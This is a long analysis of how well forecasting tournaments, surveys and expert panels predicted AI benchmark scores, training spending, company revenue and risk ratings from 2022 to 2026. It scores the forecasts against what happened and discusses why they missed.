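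*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from these two rounds that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year. The data can't show much of an improvement, because researchers registered no numerical forecasts in the first year, and the only researchers' forecasts Steinhardt could score in the second were his own two. He also judged forecasts for 2024 by experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but the results were not in yet, so he compared them with newer Metaculus forecasts.

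### How the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 to learn whether experts and superforecasters who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years well hold different views about the distant future. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts according to the Institute's 2025 announcement of the results, but *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) swaps the two numbers. The experts included specialists in AI, biological risk, nuclear weapons and existential risk in general.

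The participants first made forecasts on their own, then held online discussions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate, and the participants forecast again. Each team wrote up the main arguments on both sides.

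The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments and scored the short-term questions against outcomes. They could not wait for the outcomes of distant events, such as human extinction by 2100, so they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This gives people a reason to think hard about questions that may take decades to resolve, but it can also reward them for sharing a common mistake.

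### What the tournament expected of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the September 2025 scoring and highlights four AI outcomes. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth was AI reaching the gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The table shows how likely each group thought AI was to score at least this high, or to reach gold at least this early.

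| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The scores were unknown in 2022, so participants could not be asked how likely these exact scores were, and an analyst has to estimate those probabilities from the forecast distributions. On numeric questions, participants typically gave several percentiles, such as the median, which they thought the actual score had a 50% chance of falling below, and the 95th percentile, which they thought it had only a 5% chance of exceeding. The AI experts' combined forecast for MATH in 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Suppose that the best system had scored 90%, which is two thirds of the way from 80% to 95%. If percentiles rise in a straight line between those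 two points, 90% is two thirds of the way from the 50th percentile to the 95th, which is the 80th. The experts would then have given a 20% chance to a score of 90% or more.

A bell curve through the same two points gives 14% instead of 20%, so a gap of a few percentage points between two such probabilities may come only from the analyst's choice of curve. Most of the differences between groups in the table are larger than that. For the Olympiad, the calculation uses dates instead of scores and adds up the probability that a group had placed on July 2025 or earlier.

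Subtracting each probability from 100 gives the outcome percentile. The superforecasters' four percentiles range from about 80 to 98. The experts' range from about 57 to 91, with the lowest, for QuALITY, near the middle of their distribution. If forecasts are calibrated, probabilities like those in the table should average about 50% over many questions. With four independent outcomes, calibrated forecasters would average 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about 0.1% of the time. The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models helped with all of them, so bad luck is a more plausible explanation than it would be if they were. The superforecasters' errors are still hard to explain by luck alone.

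### Why the superforecasters missed by more

The superforecasters started with much lower forecasts for MATH. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, barely above what Minerva scored that summer. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters failed to anticipate Minerva, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it before the first forecasts were due. By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a lot, and one participant had cited the first round of the Hypermind contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but their final forecasts were still too low.

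This was already visible in August 2023, when Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the best MMLU score in 2024 would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would be above the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. The Metaculus crowd had an extra year of news, including the release of GPT-4, so it wasn't necessarily better at forecasting. But the comparisons show that GPT-4 already accounted for most of the progress that the superforecasters had allowed for, with more than a year left.

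The teams' written arguments about when more general AI would arrive, which Hadshar collected, may also explain why many participants expected slow progress. Some thought that current methods would hit a limit, or that skill at single tasks would not carry over to a system that had to do many. Others pointed to a long history of AI enthusiasts promising too much. One team cited Charles Dillon's 2021 scoring of Metaculus questions as a sign that even the Metaculus crowd was too optimistic about technology. Other participants argued that AI had recently been reaching milestones sooner than experts predicted, which turned out to be a better guide to progress on the benchmarks.

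Discussion may also have made the superforecasters' mistakes more alike. During the tournament, the spread of their median estimates for when an AI system would first pass a set of demanding tests shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Such agreement is useful if it comes from sharing good information, but not if everyone is relying on the same history of failed AI predictions.

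One weakness of the comparison with experts is that few AI specialists took part. Nine answered the question about the demanding tests, and only five answered one about human-level AI. With groups this small, one or two well-informed people can move the median. Some participants had inside information. One said in the discussion of Steinhardt's second review that he had skipped the tournament's MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result months before the public did. If anyone else knew the result and answered anyway, the group's forecast would look better for reasons unrelated to judgement. The Institute's later panel has far more AI experts and should give a better comparison.

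### Spending and efficiency

Participants in the tournament also forecast how many dollars' worth of computing power the largest AI experiment would use by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Other questions covered the price of computing power and the efficiency of training image-recognition systems. The Institute's summary gives no scores for these questions, but other estimates allow a rough check on two of them.

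Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports median forecasts for the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. The experts included people from other fields as well as AI specialists. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such spending, estimated in 2023 that the largest training run of that year cost about $60 million. If that estimate is right, the superforecasters' median was too low before 2024 began, because the record can't go down. The experts' median could be right only if no training run in 2024 cost more than the 2023 record.

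The participants had plausible reasons for their low forecasts of training spending. The cost of the largest training runs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. Technology companies were cutting their budgets, and some teams thought that developers were running short of text to train on. One team noted that if an older trend had held, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. That gap was a good reason to distrust the old trend, but not to expect nearly flat spending. Judging by their forecasts for 2024 and 2050, the superforecasters expected spending to grow by between 6% and 11% a year and the experts by between 6% and 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%.

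The forecasts for 2030 were even further below what others expected. Both groups thought the most expensive training run by then would cost between about $100 million and $180 million. Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence in 2023, expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on her post pointed out that the experts had started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the debate, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. If Cotra was right about spending, the debate made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

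On efficiency, forecasters predicted how much less computing power researchers would need to train a system to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. By 2019 researchers had cut the requirement by a factor of 44, an efficiency improvement of about 72% a year. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 and 2030 imply improvements of 23% to 58% a year, and the experts' imply 41% to 70%, so both groups expected slower progress than in the past. That could still prove reasonable, because the data source rarely added new results and some participants doubted that anyone would keep working on such an old target. The official figure might therefore be low only because researchers had lost interest in the test.

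### The opposite error on climate technology

The participants expected too much, rather than too little, of two technologies for fighting climate change. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air, and the experts expected 0.60 million. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount, 0.01 million tonnes.

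These errors make it unlikely that general caution about new technology alone explains the low AI forecasts. However, the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did on all four AI outcomes and both climate technologies. This made them less accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. Whether expertise appears to beat forecasting skill therefore depends on which questions are scored.

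The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The four AI outcomes had little effect on the overall scores because there were 38 questions, which helps to explain this result. If, to use invented numbers, the superforecasters scored half a standard deviation worse than the experts on each of those four questions and 0.06 better on each of the other 34, the two groups' overall scores would be almost identical.

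Many of the other questions also left little room for either group to outscore the other. Some asked about quantities that change slowly, and others about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who gave such an event a 1% chance would get nearly the same Brier score as one who gave it 3%. The questions were still hard enough that a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about where the bottom 3% of participants would be.

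For this comparison, the Institute scored experts on questions in their own field, so AI specialists supplied the expert forecasts on AI and other specialists supplied those on climate and weapons. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't mean that AI specialists and superforecasters were equally good at forecasting AI. The AI specialists did better on all four AI outcomes that the Institute highlighted.

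### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The Institute had hoped that short-term results would help settle whom to believe about long-term dangers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts thought catastrophe more likely than the superforecasters did, especially catastrophe caused by AI. The experts also underestimated the pace of AI progress by less. Four months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' views on risk closer, even though participants could win money for persuading others.

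The short-term results didn't settle the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts did give lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source, according to the Institute's 2023 announcement of the tournament's first findings. But someone can be good at predicting what others believe without being good at predicting what will happen. The superforecasters probably understood each other's views on AI fairly well, yet most of them were wrong about the benchmarks.

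Overall accuracy is also a crude way to judge participants' views on AI risk, because most of the resolved questions were about other topics. A participant could do well by giving low probabilities to nuclear and biological attacks while badly underestimating language models. A more relevant comparison would be whether the people who were right about MATH and MMLU were also more worried about AI, but even that would be unreliable with so few AI specialists and AI outcomes.

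The estimates of the distant future were unstable, which would hide any link between them and accuracy. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that by 2050 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap systems that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation of the economy, so the two answers may not contradict each other. But in the same survey they put the chance of a year of explosive economic growth at 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, even though the chance can't be lower by the later date.

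The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI specialists who answered gave it 9%.

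## How accurate were one-year forecasts for 2025?

The tournament's benchmark questions were about scores two or more years ahead. AI Digest ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which every question was about the end of that year, roughly a year ahead. It covered scores on five benchmarks, four risk levels reported by OpenAI, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about technology.

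The organisers recruited respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). According to Epoch AI, 73% of the respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The survey defined this as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly for humanity.

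Few groups of forecasters expected faster progress than this one, so if it underestimated progress, most other forecasters probably did too. More typical forecasters may have underestimated progress even if this group was right on average.

### Benchmark scores

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and clearly too low on the other two.

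| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple office and web tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
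| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics with answers a program can check | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. Five coin tosses give at least four heads 19% of the time, so the benchmarks alone are weak evidence that the forecasts were systematically too low.

The biggest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test. Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely mistakes in what they wrote. Some stressed how hard the tasks were without extending the trend in scores. Many thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, which would suggest a dangerous model and attract scrutiny.

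An outdated starting figure also contributed. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. If every respondent had added ten points to their forecast, the median would have been 72% and the miss half as large.

Respondents had sensible reasons to expect a score near 90% on SWE-Bench Verified. The tasks suit models that reason step by step, companies work hard to do well on this benchmark, and scores often rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the range. Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that the respondents were wrong, because faulty problems probably make up only 5% to 10% of the benchmark, and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems in Epoch AI's own tests.

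The starting figure may partly explain the error here too. OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for o3, and some respondents reasoned from about 72%. But Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score, because o3 had five attempts at each problem and OpenAI took the best one. By their rules, the record at the end of December 2024 was 62%, so anyone who reasoned from 72% started ten points too high. The scenario *AI 2027* also started from 72% and overshot. It forecast 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Other survey respondents started too low, from 55%, the figure in the survey before the organisers updated it.

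The RE-Bench result is less certain than the table suggests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built the benchmark from seven problems in which a system has to improve working code. Leaving the code unchanged scores 0, and matching an expert's reference solution scores 1. In eight hours, the median human expert scores 0.66, and an expert at the 90th percentile scores 1.22. The 1.13 in the table is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Nobody had tested two other leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. If either would have scored higher, the forecast was too low.

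Some respondents gave RE-Bench forecasts above 1.82, which Epoch AI treats as the highest possible score. That number is the average of the estimated ceilings for the seven problems, which assume a week of human work. Binksmith and colleagues put the maximum without a time limit at around 2.0, so a forecast of 1.9 was extreme but possible.

A different problem with OSWorld is that its maintainers keep changing it. They altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since rewritten about a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. The 24.5% and 72.6% scores therefore come from different versions of the test, and some of the apparent underestimate may come from the changes. Epoch AI first put the result at 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close, then corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

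Respondents with low OSWorld forecasts often argued that the tasks required models to understand images of the screen, which language models did badly. Epoch AI thinks they overstated this, because a model can do much of the benchmark without using the graphical interface. By mid-June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3%, which was almost exactly right. However, its 11 forecasters could see almost six more months of results than the survey respondents.

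### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecasts

The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, but it combines answers given before and after OpenAI announced, in the second half of December, that o3 had scored about 24%. The best score when the survey opened was 2%. Epoch AI reports that the median answer before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median answer afterwards was around 10% too high.

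The 30% must mean percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24% had already passed the earlier group's median for the end of 2025. That would put the earlier median near 10% and, if the later figure is also in points, the later median near 50%. The errors partly cancelled when the organisers pooled the answers, and a different mix of early and late respondents would have given a different median. About a third of the people on the final leaderboard had answered before o3.

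The earlier group missed a jump that came within weeks. FrontierMath was less than two months old, so they had almost no trend to extend, much like the forecasters who predicted MATH scores in 2021. The later group seems to have read too much into a single result. Epoch AI's analyst admits to the same mistake, having written in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. The analyst reasoned that about three quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below, so a model that could do most graduate-level problems might score close to 75%. But those difficulty levels did not reliably predict which problems AI could solve.

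A change of evaluator may explain some of the later group's error. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's, which often gives lower scores. Epoch AI's best measurement of o3 was 18.7%, so respondents who reasoned from 24% started about five points too high by the measure that decided the question.

### Risk levels

The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, the company rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before accounting for safety measures. A higher rating means a more capable model, so a forecast that gave too low a probability was too pessimistic about AI progress.

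| Risk area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Unresolved |

For the three resolved questions, these medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The probabilities were too low by an average of 48 percentage points. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were systematically low, since three independent events with these probabilities would all happen about 12% of the time. The three ratings were also not independent, because one company assigned them all and better general models raise all of them.

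Most of the error came from the weapons question. A model could reach the high level by helping an expert develop a truly new kind of threat, or by helping someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a known one. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. Respondents didn't expect the second, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met that condition.

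It is debatable whether the weapons question should count. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved because the new framework tracked those risks differently. They planned to do the same with the persuasion question because OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The organisers later resolved the weapons question as Yes. Without it, the average Brier score is 0.14, and the respondents look fairly good at predicting OpenAI's ratings.

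### Revenue and public concern

Respondents were furthest off on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

One possible explanation is that people misread the question and forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of December's revenue multiplied by 12. The total would be much lower because the companies were growing all year. Epoch AI checked the 33 written rationales and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. Anyone who multiplied the organisers' annualised figure by an expected growth rate would also have answered the right question, even if they missed the word "annualised".

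The organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because OpenAI's share, $3.6 billion, dated from August 2024. By December, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $21.8 billion from the December total, so the old figure accounts for about 40% of the miss. Epoch AI's estimate implies a smaller share. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which would have reduced the miss by only about a fifth.

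The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while the forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. The lower figure happens to match Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's yearly growth since it first reached $1 billion, but Anthropic grew about tenfold a year over the equivalent period. Respondents who applied one growth rate to the three companies' combined revenue would have missed Anthropic's effect, because a small company growing tenfold a year soon makes up a large part of the total.

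The survey also gave respondents a reason to forecast more than $16 billion. It included OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for the whole of 2025, and the annualised figure for December would have to be higher. A total of $16 billion left only $4.4 billion for OpenAI's growth during the year and for the other two companies. In February 2025, nine forecasters in a group run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team answered the same question on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025), and their median of $18.2 billion was also too low.

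Respondents overestimated public concern about AI. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, about 0.4% gave an answer that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. The few people who forecast more than 5% often expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents just picked a small round number, which would make the median a poor measure of what they believed about public opinion.

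### How good were the ranges?

Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and between 111 and 149 people gave a valid one for each question below.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Company revenue | 57.7% |

About 77% of all 906 ranges contained the actual outcome, so the people who gave ranges were only slightly overconfident on average. But the ranges cover only seven outcomes. Revenue grew faster than almost everyone expected and fell outside many people's ranges at once, and another such surprise would have lowered the average noticeably. The OSWorld figure may also be too high, since Epoch AI's discussion of that benchmark still uses the old result of 66.3%.

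### Who forecast best?

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmarks, the group that expected it later had a slightly better average score, +0.059 against −0.014, on a leaderboard where scores range from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would arise 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

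This makes it hard to use the survey as evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030, which the AI Futures Project says could naively be read as a sign that AI is on track for 2030. But people who expected it later did at least as well on the same benchmarks. Someone can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks and think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

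The timing of an answer probably mattered more. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st out of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3. Two of his colleagues who answered after o3 came 10th and 16th. All three did well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which changed less than the median forecast. They did worst on SWE-Bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

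Ajeya Cotra came third despite answering on 13 December, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. When she scored her own entry on Planned Obsolescence, she found she had been somewhat too bullish on benchmarks and much too bearish on revenue. Her forecasts were too high for almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 beat her forecast within days. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's real-world usefulness.

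Her revenue forecast was about $17 billion. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for total 2025 revenue, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. She then realised that she had probably just multiplied the organisers' starting figure by a growth rate. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $23 billion, which was still too low but much closer.

### The 2026 survey so far

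AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey, which closed on 25 January 2026 and asked about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up programming. They do not seem to have published the median forecasts, and most of the questions refer to the end of December 2026. Other people's forecasts on the same subjects give some idea of how 2026 compares with expectations, and so far some have been too high and others too low.

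One survey question concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. In January the top score was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 169. Traders on Manifold's play-money market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* put the chance of a score of 170 or more at about 62%. On Metaculus, 143 forecasters expected the index to reach 164 by 30 April, on a question that closed only a month before that date. It reached 159, five points below the forecast.

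Progress in programming has been faster than expected. METR measures it with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model can complete about half the time. The longest was 4 hours and 49 minutes in January, and Cotra's median forecast for December was 24 hours, which implies a doubling about every five months. By early March she thought her forecast was clearly too low. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) likewise reports that AI agents improved at coding faster than its staff had expected. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which matches another of the survey's questions, put the chance of a doubling time under five months at about 78%.

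Revenue also looks likely to beat at least some of the forecasts again. Cotra's median for the three companies in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 60% range from $60 billion to $300 billion. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Cotra also expected a FrontierMath score of about 80% by December, but it had reached 94% by September.

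Cotra also forecast whether AI would be able to do ten specific tasks by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviewed these forecasts as of 13 August. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel. Among the harder tasks, she thought AI had met the spirit of her forecast about publishing in a top mathematics journal, though some people doubted that it could write the paper without help. It was still nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

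Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of completed tasks is less striking. Her probabilities implied that AI systems would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace. The actual number was between two and four, depending on how strictly one judges. She also notes that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI systems than most work.

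## How are the forecasts of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel holding up?

The Forecasting Research Institute sought out prominent computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whereas the respondents to AI Digest's survey volunteered. The panel began in June 2025 and is due to run through 2028. About once a month, its members answer five or six questions on subjects from benchmark scores to self-driving taxis.

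So far, AI has mostly progressed faster than the panel's median forecasts. Enough has happened since 2025 to check some of them, but few of the questions have reached their closing dates. The Institute has published the medians from each monthly survey but does not appear to have scored the panel's forecasts as a whole.

### Who is on the panel and how the Institute scores it

The 339 experts include 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel has far more AI specialists than the 2022 tournament, where fewer than ten answered some of the AI questions. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions as the experts. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and spend a median of 44 minutes on each. Superforecasters receive half as much and spend a median of 90 minutes. Accurate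 forecasters can also win prizes.

The respondents differed somewhat from the full group of people invited. Murphy and colleagues report that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI developers, compared with 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, the results barely changed. The four kinds of expert also gave similar forecasts. Of the 408 comparisons between them reported in the Institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. So a different mix of these experts would probably have made much the same errors.

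For most numeric questions, panellists give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The Institute scores each one with a rule called the pinball loss. If q is the forecast for percentile τ (written as a fraction, such as 0.75) and x is the outcome, then:

Loss = τ(x − q) if x ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − x) if x < q

A lower loss is better. Under this rule, a 75th percentile that is too low adds three times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount, because the outcome should exceed the 75th percentile only a quarter of the time. On the first FrontierMath question, the experts' typical 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The three losses are 4.35, 4.85 and 0.15, for a total of about 9.4. The public's percentiles of 20%, 27% and 35% give a total of 16.3.

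The panel will settle some questions by voting. For one, panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The experts' average for "rapid" was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The Institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. For example, a panellist could predict that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and be certain that most of the panel won't.

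### The forecasts and what happened

Several of the outcomes below come from Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and compared how well different groups had done.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 1 January 2026 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 40.7% |
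| FrontierMath, 1 January 2028 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, 1 January 2031 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | Experts 4% | 5.7% |
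| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |

Panellists answered the FrontierMath question in the summer of 2025, when the best score they saw was 19%. By the end of the year, Epoch AI put the best score at 40.7%. The experts moderately underestimated progress, as the result was just below their 75th percentile, and the public underestimated it by more, as the result was well above theirs.

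The forecasts for later years were much further off. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, above the experts' 75th percentile of 93% for January 2031. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had expected a score of 90% or more by then. The median expert had thought this much progress would take more than five years, but it took little more than one. Some panellists with low forecasts had argued that the fastest progress was over, or that AI companies didn't care much about mathematics. One with a high forecast pointed to the MATH benchmark, where the best score had risen from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024.

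LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI systems on difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts surveyed in late 2025 expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

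That conclusion is right, but the test is very small. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems. When the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. A new model that could solve just those three would have scored 20%, which is more than the median expert expected by the end of 2026. Todd gives a higher figure than the Institute, 53% by the end of 2025, possibly because the problems change over time. Both figures are far above the forecast.

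The time-horizon question in the 2026 survey asked for the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the 50% used for the METR figures. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

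Todd writes that three hours was a common forecast and that AI had already reached it in April, eight months early. He may be counting from the model's announcement instead of METR's result. The 3.1-hour result passed the public's median forecast, but not the experts' 3.4 hours or the superforecasters' 3.5. It did not prove those two forecasts wrong, but they already looked low in May, because the record had to grow by only about another tenth in more than seven months to reach them.

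The panel underestimated the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2025, but overestimated how fast that share would grow. The organisers had told panellists that the share was about 2% in late 2024, so the median forecast of 4% for 2025 implied a doubling. The researchers who produced the 2% estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Todd reports 5.7% for 2025, which is about 40% above that midpoint. If the experts had seen the revised figure and still expected a doubling, they would have forecast about 8%, which would have been too high. The outcome was also below their typical 75th percentile of 6%.

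The revenue error was simpler. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion implied that revenue would triple over the year, as it had in 2024. But revenue had more than quadrupled in 2025, and it passed $90 billion by July 2026.

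### The Millennium Prize question

Panellists also seem to have underestimated AI's progress on unsolved mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2027. The medians for 2030 and 2040 were 20% and 60%, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

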